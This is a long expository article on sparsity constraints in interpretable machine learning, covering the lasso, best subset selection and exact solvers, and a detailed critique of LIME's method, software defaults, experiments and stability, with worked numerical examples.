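# Sparsity constraints as a route to simplicity in interpretable machine learning

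## What a sparsity constraint is and how it is imposed

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each of its inputs by a number and adding up the results. The inputs, called features, might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or the counts of certain words in an email. The multipliers, called coefficients, are the model's parameters, meaning the numbers that training sets from data. With four features, anyone can read the model. A positive coefficient pushes the prediction up and a negative one pushes it down, and if the features share a common scale, a larger coefficient means a stronger effect. With four hundred features, the arithmetic is the same, but nobody can keep all the coefficients in mind. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), an overview of the field, says that linear models with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms "are not that interpretable anymore".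 In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested that a linear model with enough features could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

A sparsity constraint is a limit or penalty that forces most entries of a solution to be exactly zero, leaving a few nonzero parameters. A feature with a zero coefficient has no effect on the prediction, so the reader can ignore it, whereas a coefficient of 0.001 is still a term that someone has to read and account for. Watson and Floridi (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, observed that researchers in interpretable machine learning typically impose such constraints to ensure "a manageable number of nonzero parameters", and cited LIME, counterfactual explanations and optimal rule lists as examples. They tied simplicity to what a particular person can understand and did not equate it with having few parameters.

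Work on sparsity often uses two measures of a list of numbers. The L0 count is the number of nonzero entries, so the list (3, 0, −0.5, 0) has an L0 count of 2. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, here 3.5. Multiplying the whole list by ten raises the L1 norm to 35 but leaves the L0 count at 2. A reader who wants a short model cares about the L0 count, but most software works with the L1 norm.

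### Limits and penalties

Training a model means searching for the parameters with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. For linear models the usual loss is the squared error, and the coefficients that minimise it without a constraint are called the least-squares coefficients.

One way to impose sparsity is to set a hard limit. The analyst picks a number K and looks for the lowest loss among all coefficient lists with at most K nonzero entries. Statisticians call this best subset selection. The other way is to add a penalty to the loss and minimise the total. The penalty is a measure of the coefficients' size multiplied by a strength λ. If the measure is the L0 count, every nonzero coefficient adds λ to the total, whatever its size. If the measure is the L1 norm, each coefficient adds λ times its absolute value. Linear regression with an L1 penalty is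 called the lasso.

For the L1 norm, it makes little difference whether the analyst uses a cap or a penalty, because every solution under a cap is also the solution for some penalty strength, and vice versa. With the L0 count, a cap can select models that no penalty would. Suppose the best model with no features has a loss of 10, the best with one feature a loss of 9, and the best with two a loss of 2, as can happen when the outcome depends on the difference between two nearly identical features. With a penalty of λ per feature, the totals are 10, 9 + λ and 2 + 2λ. The one-feature model beats the empty model only if λ is below 1, and beats the two-feature model only if λ is above 7, so no value of λ selects it. An analyst who needs a model with a specific number of features therefore needs the cap.

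Finding the best K features is hard. Fitting them once they are chosen is quick, because it is ordinary least squares. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 100, and the analyst cannot safely build the set one feature at a time, because a feature that looks worthless alone may be valuable beside another. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Trying every subset of K features out of N takes time that grows roughly as N to the power K. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021) showed in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* that no algorithm can lower that exponent in the worst case, provided that a popular conjecture about graphs holds. Their proof turns a graph into a regression problem with one feature per node, so that finding the best K-feature fit would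 also find the group of K nodes, all connected to one another, with the lowest total weight.

The worst cases arise only when features are correlated. When they are uncorrelated, a hard limit of K features can be applied simply by ranking the least-squares coefficients by absolute value and keeping the K largest.

### An example with three coefficients

In this example, a linear model has three uncorrelated features, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with least-squares coefficients of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4. The loss is half the mean squared error. Moving a coefficient a distance d from its least-squares value then raises the loss by d²/2, and the analyst can choose each coefficient separately.

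An L1 penalty of strength 1 adds |b| to the loss for each coefficient b. Raising the second coefficient from zero at first lowers the original loss at a rate of 1.2 per unit and raises the penalty at a rate of 1, so the total falls. The reduction in loss per unit shrinks as the coefficient grows and reaches 1 when the coefficient is 0.2, where the total is lowest. The third coefficient stays at exactly zero, because raising it from there would lower the original loss at a rate of only 0.4, less than the penalty's rate of 1. The first coefficient ends at 2.0. In general, the L1 penalty moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount and sets to zero those that would cross it.

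A squared (L2) penalty, used in ridge regression, behaves differently near zero. Suppose the penalty on each coefficient b is b²/2, again at strength 1. The penalty then grows at rate b, which is zero when b is zero, so any feature that reduces the error even slightly gets a nonzero coefficient. The reduction in error and the increase in penalty balance at half the least-squares value, giving coefficients of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2. A stronger penalty shrinks all three further, but no finite strength makes any of them zero.

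| Constraint | First | Second | Third | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (least squares) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, strength 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Squared penalty, strength 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.325 |
| Hard limit of one | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The numbers for the squared penalty depend on whether it includes a factor of one half. Ryan Tibshirani's lecture notes *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* leave it out, and their formula would give 1.0, 0.4 and 0.13. This choice does not affect whether any of the numbers are zero.

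The last column of the table shows that the hard limit fits the training data better than the L1 penalty, even though it leaves one feature in the model and the L1 penalty leaves two. The L1 penalty grows with the size of the coefficients, so it has shrunk the one large coefficient from 3.0 to 2.0, and anyone who reads 2.0 as the strength of the effect will underestimate it. Some procedures, including LIME's K-Lasso routine, use the lasso only to choose the features and then refit those by least squares.

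When features are correlated, the coefficients can no longer be solved for separately, but a diagram can show why an L1 constraint often sets some of them to zero. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) presents this diagram for two coefficients, with one on each axis. Pairs of coefficients whose L1 norm stays under a cap fill a square with its four corners on the axes, while a cap on the sum of squares gives a disc. Pairs with equal loss form ellipses around the least-squares solution. The constrained solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the permitted region. The ellipse often touches the square at a corner, where one coefficient is zero, whereas the disc has no corners.

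Other penalties also produce zeros. Suppose we penalize each coefficient by its absolute value raised to some power. Ryan Tibshirani's notes point out that any power of 1 or less will give sparse solutions. But only powers of 1 or more keep the problem convex, so that a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest. A power of exactly 1, which gives the L1 norm, is the only choice with both properties, and this is why the L1 norm became the standard substitute for the L0 count. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) says the substitution is made "for computational reasons".

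### From subset selection to the lasso and exact solvers

Statisticians usually trace subset selection to two 1967 papers, one by Beale and colleagues and one by Hocking and Leslie, and ridge regression to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970. By the 1990s these were the two standard ways of improving on least squares, and Robert Tibshirani was satisfied with neither. Subset selection produced interpretable models, but because it either keeps a feature or drops it, a small change in the data could produce a very different model. Ridge regression was stable, but it set no coefficients to zero and so did not give "an easily interpretable model". Tibshirani proposed the lasso to get both interpretability and stability. Geophysicists had used an L1 penalty a decade earlier, but his paper gave the method its name and made it popular.

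His first real example was a study of men about to have surgery for prostate cancer, which used eight clinical measures to predict the level of an antigen in the blood. He set the cap on the L1 norm using a standard estimate of prediction error, and the lasso kept three measures, which were the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Subset selection chose the same three. He then refitted the lasso to 200 resampled versions of the data. For six of the eight measures, the central 90% of the coefficients included zero. Prostate weight was one of the six, so even in this small, well-behaved example, the evidence for one of the three selected features was rather thin.

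The lasso selects features less reliably when they are correlated. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) explain in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* that, to predict well, it then brings in many nonzero coefficients, including some for features that are pure noise, and that raising the penalty to remove these starts to remove real predictors too. Theorems guarantee that the lasso will find the right features, but only under conditions that Ryan Tibshirani calls hard to believe in his notes, and at least one of which nobody can check on real data. If two features are identical, the lasso has no unique solution and can split the weight between them in any proportion or give all of it to one. A zero coefficient in a lasso model is therefore weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

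Bertsimas and colleagues set out to solve the problem exactly, with a hard limit on the number of features. Most statisticians considered this intractable, with some reason, since the popular software for it did not go beyond about 30 features. But Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that better algorithms and faster machines had together sped up integer optimisation about 200 billion times in twenty-five years. Their method gives each feature a switch that is either on or off. The solver fixes some of the switches and lets the rest take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. The lowest loss in this relaxed problem is a lower bound on the loss of every real subset that agrees with the fixed switches. If the bound is above the loss of the best subset found so far, the solver can discard all of those subsets without checking them individually. With hundreds of features and thousands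 of cases, the method found the best subset and proved it was the best within minutes. With one or two thousand features and no more than a hundred cases, it still found good answers in minutes, but the proofs took hours.

Such solvers can now handle much larger problems. *El0ps* (2025) packages one as a Python toolbox. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, certified the best 25 of 89,989 features on a drug-discovery dataset, out of more than 10⁹⁸ possible subsets. This took 629 seconds, or 84 with a graphics processor. However, the number of features alone is a poor guide to difficulty. On a bank's customer data with only 4,735 features, finding the best six took 345 seconds and the best nine took 3,060, while the search for the best ten reached the two-hour time limit with a gap of 0.01% still open.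 A run with a graphics processor closed that gap in 3,135 seconds. These results don't contradict Gupte and Vaikuntanathan's, which concerns the worst possible data rather than datasets like these. Liu and colleagues also add a squared penalty and a cap on the size of each coefficient to the hard limit, so "best" means best by that measure.

Evidence on how well exact solutions perform is mixed. Bertsimas and colleagues reported that best subsets were sparser than lasso models and predicted well. A later comparison, which Ryan Tibshirani co-authored and cites in his notes, found that best subset selection does poorly unless the signal is extremely strong relative to the noise. The example above suggests why both could be right. The hard limit left the coefficient of 3.0 unchanged, which is ideal if 3.0 is accurate but harmful if much of it is noise. The lasso shrinks coefficients, which reduces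 errors along with effects. An exact solver proves that no other subset of the same size fits the training data better. This is useful to someone who will act on the list of features, but it doesn't prove that those features are the right ones.

### Why researchers want few nonzero parameters

Robert Tibshirani gave two reasons for his method, first prediction accuracy and then interpretation. Least-squares coefficients are right on average but vary a lot from sample to sample. Shrinking some of them or setting them to zero adds a little bias but reduces variance by more. When there are more features than cases, infinitely many coefficient lists fit the data equally well, and assuming that only a few features matter is one way to choose among them. These statistical reasons for sparsity apply even if nobody ever looks at the model. A model with fewer terms also runs faster and requires fewer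 measurements.

These motives often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one benefit of sparsity for evidence of another. But they can call for different penalty strengths. Analysts usually choose the strength that predicts best on held-out data, which may leave three features or three hundred. *LCEN* (2024), which introduces a feature-selection algorithm, warns that even a linear model becomes unwieldy with hundreds or thousands of coefficients. A lasso model can have that many and still count as sparse in the statistical sense. Someone who wants a model they can read may have to increase the penalty further and give up some accuracy.

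Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable by Design*, recommend sparse models for high-stakes predictions in medicine. They argue that a small set of features makes a model's reasoning easier for a person to follow. Their example is a lasso survival model that selects a few prognostic factors from a large set of gene measurements.

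A sparse model is not always easy to interpret. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) treats sparsity as a useful but incomplete proxy for interpretability, and gives a toy example of a problem that counting parameters would not reveal. A model with only two parameters predicts a child's age from height and weight, with coefficients of 2.12 and −0.94 on standardised features. The negative sign seems to mean that heavier children are younger, but in the data weight rises with age. The sign is negative because height and weight are strongly correlated (0.9), and the coefficient describes the effect of weight among children of the same height.

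### What gets counted

The constraints described so far limit the number of nonzero coefficients in a model. The methods that Watson and Floridi cite apply the same idea in quite different ways. LIME explains one output of a black box, which is a model that can be queried for outputs but whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. It fits a small linear model to imitate the black box near that one case, and limits the number of nonzero coefficients in the imitation while leaving the black box unchanged. A counterfactual explanation tells a person how their inputs would have had to differ for the model to give another output, such as a loan approved instead of refused. The constraint limits how many of these differences are nonzero, that is, how many inputs change. An optimal rule list is a model made up entirely of if-then rules, and the constraint limits the number of rules.

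Sparsity constraints can also apply to a neural network's weights or to its units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, or nodes. They are fixed once training ends, and a researcher can force most of them to zero. Which units are active, however, depends on the input. A network with no zero weights can still activate only a few units on any given input.

Even for a single model, sparsity depends on which unit is counted. Bektaş and Gönen describe a method that selects whole biological pathways, each representing a group of genes. A model that uses two pathways is very sparse if we count pathways, but it may not be if we count genes, because those pathways may contain a great many of them.

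Another distinction is between whole-model sparsity, which means few parameters, rules or leaves in the entire model, and decision sparsity, which means few features are needed to account for one decision. Lipton noticed that the two can differ in a decision tree, where each case follows a single path of yes-or-no tests from the root to a leaf. A tree ten tests deep may have 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to take in, but any one decision can be explained with at most ten tests. Rule lists are designed for whole-model sparsity. LIME and counterfactual explanations provide only decision sparsity, so a person who has read one of their short explanations may know very little about how the model decides other cases.

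## LIME: explaining one prediction with a few features

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction of a black box with a short list of weighted features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and released free software for it. Their first illustration is a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. A doctor can check this list against her knowledge of the disease before acting on the prediction.

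They wanted such explanations partly because accuracy figures can mislead. They cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome in both the training and test data. A model that relied on the ID number would score well on both and fail on new patients. This fault would be very hard to spot from the predictions alone, but easy if "patient ID" appeared in a list of reasons.

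LIME keeps the list of features short so that readers can take it in. Ribeiro and colleagues write that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight. They also point out that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text, so LIME limits the number of features only in the explanation, not in the model itself.

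A list of ten words cannot describe everything a complex model does, so Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. A feature that matters across the whole dataset may not matter near that case, and vice versa.

### From one document to a linear model

Suppose a black box gives a newsgroup post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism rather than Christianity, and someone wants to know why. LIME first needs units for the explanation, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. For text, the units are the distinct words in the post. LIME writes the post as a list of ones, one per word, and a zero means that the word is missing. The black box may work with quite different inputs, such as word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode how people use a word.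 For images, the units are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels, and a zero means that LIME has greyed out the patch.

LIME then makes thousands of altered copies of the post by deleting words. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then which ones. Deleting a word removes every occurrence of it. LIME sends each copy to the black box and records the probability it returns. It needs nothing else from the black box, so it works with any model that accepts queries.

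LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The weight of a copy is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst sets. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives a formula for the weight in the released software, where it depends only on the fraction of words that LIME has deleted. At the default width, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has a weight of 0.02. The average copy has lost about half of the post's words, so LIME's local neighbourhood is rather wide and contains many texts that nobody would write. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

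Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the copies. The ones and zeros are the features, the black box's probabilities are the outcome, and the loss is the squared error multiplied by each copy's weight. This linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.2 for a word means that deleting the word lowers the surrogate's output by 0.2.

LIME deletes several words at once, so it can detect effects that single deletions miss. Suppose that the black box returns 0.9 whenever a post contains "Host" or "Posting", two words from the header of a newsgroup message, and 0.1 otherwise. If a post contains both words, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a method that deletes one word at a time would give neither any importance. LIME also uses copies of the post that lack both. If the four combinations of the two words are equally common and have equal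 weight, least squares gives each word a coefficient of 0.4, with a constant of 0.3, and the explanation correctly names both words.

The same example shows how a linear surrogate can mislead. For the original post it gives 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. A reader who sees 0.4 beside "Host" will expect the probability to fall by 0.4 without that word, but it would stay at 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues admitted that if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the result to the user. The choice of units can also rule out a good explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

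### The limit on the number of features

Ribeiro and colleagues state the general problem as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x is the case to explain, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G, such as linear models or decision trees. L measures how unfaithful g is to f, with the copies weighted by their proximity πₓ to x. Ω measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model.

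For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues used an Ω that is infinite if more than K weights are nonzero, and zero otherwise. An explanation with an infinite total can't be the minimum, so Ω sets a hard limit of K on the L0 count. Within that limit, extra features add no penalty, although this form of the objective suggests a trade-off in which each one does.

LIME does not penalize length below that limit. Adding a word to a least-squares fit never increases the error, so an explanation will normally use all K words, even if the black box relies on only two. A ten-word explanation is therefore no evidence that ten words mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that K could be as large as the user can handle, or could differ from case to case, but they used a constant in the paper and left other values to future work.

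Finding the best K words is the subset selection problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues considered intractable to solve directly. They instead used a procedure they call K-Lasso. It starts the lasso with a penalty strong enough to make every coefficient zero, then weakens the penalty so that words enter the model one by one. Once K words have entered, it discards the lasso's shrunken coefficients and refits the model by least squares using only those K words.

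For the three uncorrelated features in the previous section, with least-squares coefficients of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, K-Lasso finds the exact answer. With K set to 2, the first feature enters when the penalty strength drops below 3.0 and the second when it drops below 1.2. The procedure stops before the third enters, and the refit restores the coefficients to 3.0 and 1.2.

However, the features in LIME's own regressions are correlated because of how it makes the copies. Some copies lose many more words than others, so a copy that lacks one word is more likely to lack another. In a long text, the correlation between the presence of one word and the presence of another is about 0.33 before weighting and about 0.2 after weighting at the software's default width. K-Lasso may therefore miss the best set of K words, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not report how often it does.

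For short texts, the exact problem is fairly small. A post with 30 distinct words has 593,775 possible sets of six, which a computer can check one by one. K-Lasso's advantage there is speed, which matters because LIME solves a new regression for every prediction. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees. This forest had 1,000 trees. Explaining one image prediction by Inception, a neural network from Google, took about ten minutes. The running time depends on the number of copies and how fast the black box makes predictions, but not on the size of the dataset.

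### What the released software does

The Python package differs from the paper in how it chooses features, the step that makes the explanation sparse. Its documentation, *lime package*, lists the lasso path as one of several options. The default is "auto", which selects a method based on K. If K is 6 or less, the package uses forward selection, which adds one feature at a time. If K is above 6, the package fits a model with all the features, multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the case, and keeps the K features with the highest results. For text, these values are all 1, so the ranking depends only on the weights.

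Neither default uses an L1 penalty. K is 10 for text and tables unless the user changes it, so a default explanation leaves out most words or columns only because their weights rank below the top ten. *Package 'lime'*, the manual for a version in the programming language R, gives the same rule. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), which tests how reliably explanation methods rank features, mistakenly names K-Lasso, the LIME paper's method, as the Python package's default.

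| Step | 2016 paper | Python package, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing K features | Lasso path | Forward selection if K ≤ 6, otherwise highest weights |
| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression, strength 1 |
| K for text | 10, or 6 in one experiment | 10 |
| K for images | 10 in the worked example | 100,000, with 5 patches displayed |
| Number of copies | 5,000 or 15,000 | 5,000 for text and tables, 1,000 for images |

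Because the features are correlated, both default routes can miss the best set of K, as K-Lasso can.

The package also uses ridge regression for the final fit, where the paper uses least squares. *OptiLIME* (2020) argues against this. Analysts usually add a ridge penalty to protect a model from noise, but a black box returns the same answer every time, so LIME's data contain no noise and the penalty can only distort the coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau treat the penalty as negligible for text. Both can be right, because the effect depends on the width. At the default width, the copies of a long text have an average weight of about 0.5, so 5,000 of them have a total weight of about 2,500, and a penalty of strength 1 shrinks the coefficients by well under 1%. With a very small width, nearly all the copies have weights close to zero, and the penalty can dominate.

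For images, the default K of 100,000 is far above the number of patches in an ordinary image, so it does not limit how many patches the model uses. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes how the package fits a ridge model with a weight for every patch and then displays the patches with the highest positive weights, usually five. The user therefore sees a short extract from a dense model. The package also reports how well the surrogate fits the copies, but for images this score is for the model with all the patches, and a model with only the five displayed could fit much worse. Patches that count against the prediction appear only if the user asks for them.

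The experiments in the 2016 paper use text and images, but the package also handles tables, where it is less clear what deleting a feature means. Sokol and Flach (2020) report in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that the package first divides each numerical column into ranges, so an explanation might give a weight to "15 < age < 18". It then samples new rows from these ranges. Sokol and Flach observe that these rows resemble the whole dataset more than the neighbourhood of the case being explained, and that only the proximity weights correct for this.

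Because all versions of LIME sample at random, two runs on the same case can select different features. In one test in *S-LIME* (2021), the same features consistently filled only three of the five places in the explanation over 100 runs. Researchers have since proposed many variants of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts them by the problem each tries to fix.

### Tests with simulated users

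Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with simulated users and three with people. They set K to 10 or 6 and never tried two values of K on the same task. The results can therefore show whether explanations of a given length were useful, but not whether their shortness made them useful. Later researchers addressed that question more directly by varying the number of features in tests with people.

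The simulations used 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, which the models classified as positive or negative. Each dataset had 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. LIME made 15,000 copies per explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with three other ways of picking at most ten words. The greedy method removes the word that contributes most to the prediction, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has removed ten words. The Parzen method approximates the whole black box with a single smooth function and picks the ten words to which that function is most sensitive at the review being explained. The last method picks ten words at random.

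The first experiment tested LIME on models that were already interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions, which are linear models for yes-or-no outcomes, and decision trees so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. They therefore knew which words an explanation should contain. On average, LIME's explanations included over 90% of these words for both kinds of model and both datasets. The greedy method did about as well as the Parzen method on logistic regression but much worse on trees, where removing one word often has no effect, as in the example with "Host" and "Posting".

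This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words when there are few of them. But each explanation had room for ten words, and no prediction depended on more than ten. If a prediction depended on 300 words, a list of ten could include at most about 3% of them, and we can't tell from this experiment whether LIME would choose the ten most important. Wrong entries also don't lower the score. If a prediction depends on four words, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones still scores 100%.

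Mardaoui and Garreau later gave some theoretical support for the positive result. They proved that, with enough copies, the text version of LIME gives large weights to the words that a simple decision tree depends on. For a linear model, each word's weight is approximately its coefficient times its value in the document. However, their proofs cover the full set of weights and leave out the step that cuts it down to K.

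The second experiment tested whether users could tell from explanations which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy, to represent problems such as leaked data. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME or Parzen, the user subtracted the effect of any untrustworthy words in the explanation and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. With the greedy and random methods, which give no weights, the user distrusted the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy word. Simulated users judged best with LIME on both datasets and for all four black boxes, which included a random forest and a support vector machine.

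The rule for lists without weights is harsh when K is 10. If a quarter of the words are untrustworthy, ten words picked at random include none of them only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the simulated user rejects almost all such lists. Three words would include none of them 42% of the time. The size of LIME's lead over the random method, and perhaps over the greedy one, therefore depends on K, which nobody varied. The comparison with Parzen is fairer because both methods supply weights.

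The third experiment was about choosing between two models, which requires more than one explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a user has the patience for B explanations, and proposed an algorithm called submodular pick to select them. It first scores each word by the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all the explanations, so words that help explain many cases score highly. It then selects explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the total score of the words covered. Finding the best B explanations is NP-hard, but this procedure always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the highest possible total.

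To create bad models, they added ten artificial words to the reviews. Each word seemed informative in the training and validation data, where it appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but it was useless in the test data, where it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5, so validation accuracy could not be used to tell which forest was better. The simulated user looked at B explanations, marked every artificial word in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick chose correctly most often, and its advantage over LIME with randomly picked cases was greatest when the user saw only a few explanations.

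This simulated user recognises every artificial word on sight and never tires. A longer explanation is no harder for such a user to read and can only reveal more of the artificial words, so the simulation cannot measure the benefit that Ribeiro and colleagues claimed for short explanations, which only experiments with people could measure.

### Tests with people

The first two human experiments used a collection of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. A support vector machine trained on these posts reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This pattern comes from message headers and has nothing to do with religion. To measure how well a classifier would do outside this collection, Ribeiro and colleagues collected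 819 web pages about each subject.

They then removed many of the misleading features from the posts by hand and trained a second classifier on the cleaned posts. It did worse than the first on held-out posts but better on the new web pages.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

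Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The subjects knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents, with explanations of both classifiers side by side and six words in each explanation. The task had four versions, with 100 people in each, because the explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method and the documents came from either submodular pick or a random draw.

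People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, whereas anyone who went by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. LIME did better than the greedy method, and submodular pick did much better than random choice. Greedy lists also worked, which suggests that a good part of the benefit came from simply seeing some influential words, since "Posting" looks out of place whichever method selects it. No group saw the documents without explanations or with explanations of twenty or fifty words. Even with short explanations, each person had up to 72 weighted words to look over, from six documents, two classifiers and six words per explanation.

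In the second experiment, Mechanical Turk users tried to repair the worse classifier. They saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words the classifier should ignore. Ten people took part in the first round, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each of them. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. None of the participants knew about the web pages used for testing.

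Accuracy on those pages rose as people removed words, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the documents. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds produced a much better classifier in just under 11 minutes. Over the three rounds, people removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random choice. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the users and 68 by all of them.

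Short lists limit how many words people can remove in this task. Three rounds of ten explanations with ten words each can show at most 300 words, and people removed about 200. With longer lists, they probably could have removed more in each round, though they might also have worked more slowly or less carefully. Repeating the experiment with K at 5 or 20 would have measured that trade-off. The experiment also had no group that deleted words without explanations, for example from a list of the most common words in the posts, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement depended on LIME.

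For images, LIME's explanations show patches instead of words. In one example, Inception assigned a photograph of a dog playing an acoustic guitar probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". With K set to 10, the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that such an explanation can increase trust in a model even when its top answer is wrong.

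Their last experiment tested the opposite case, in which an explanation should reduce trust. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided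 by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations quite plausibly caused most of the large rise from 12 to 25, because they highlighted the snow. But every student saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so some might have noticed the snow just by looking at the same ten images again. A control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how many. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because the only classifier in the experiment was bad. If the same students had also seen explanations of a sound classifier and kept trusting it, this would have shown that LIME helps people tell good classifiers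 from bad ones and doesn't just make them more suspicious.

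## How stable and faithful LIME's short explanations are

A small example shows what an explanation loses when LIME cuts it to K features. Suppose a black box returns 0.10 plus a fixed amount for each word in a text: 0.30 for word A, 0.20 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D. The text to explain contains all four words, so the output is 0.90. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that LIME, unlike in its real sampling, deletes each word independently with probability one half and gives all the resulting copies equal weight.

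A word with weight w that is present half the time adds w²/4 to the variance of the output. The four words add 0.0225, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0025, for a total of 0.045. An explanation that keeps only A accounts for half of this variance.

| K | Words kept | Variance explained | Surrogate's output for the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 0.65 |
| 2 | A and either B or C | 72% | 0.75 |
| 3 | A, B and C | 94% | 0.85 |
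| 4 | A, B, C and D | 100% | 0.90 |

The surrogate's constant includes half the total weight of the words left out of the explanation, because each of those words appears in half the copies. This gives the best fit over all the copies, but the original text contains every word, so the surrogate's output is too low for the text it is supposed to explain. With K = 2, it returns 0.75, although its weights for the two remaining words are correct.

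Whether 72% is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who only wants the main reason for the prediction loses little when the explanation leaves out C. But if C is a patient's ID number, someone checking for leaked data could miss the leak because the explanation lists only A and B.

### Random copies and near-ties

The black box does not favour B over C, so when K is 2, chance decides which of them joins A in the explanation. Forward selection, the Python package's default when K is 6 or less, picks A first and then adds the word that best fits what A leaves unexplained. In a random set of copies, either B or C will occur with D slightly more often and be credited with part of D's effect. That word is selected, and another run may select the other. Using more copies does not fix this, because B and C remain equally likely to be chosen. Raising K to 3 does, because there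 is then room for both, and D's effect is too small to displace either.

Near-ties are probably more common than exact ties, and extra copies do help with them. If C's weight is 0.19 instead of 0.20, forward selection with 1,000 copies picks C over B in about one run in 80. The lasso path in the original paper would do so in about one run in six, because it adds the second word before A has received its full weight, and the rest of A's effect adds to the noise. It needs five times as many copies to be as reliable as forward selection.

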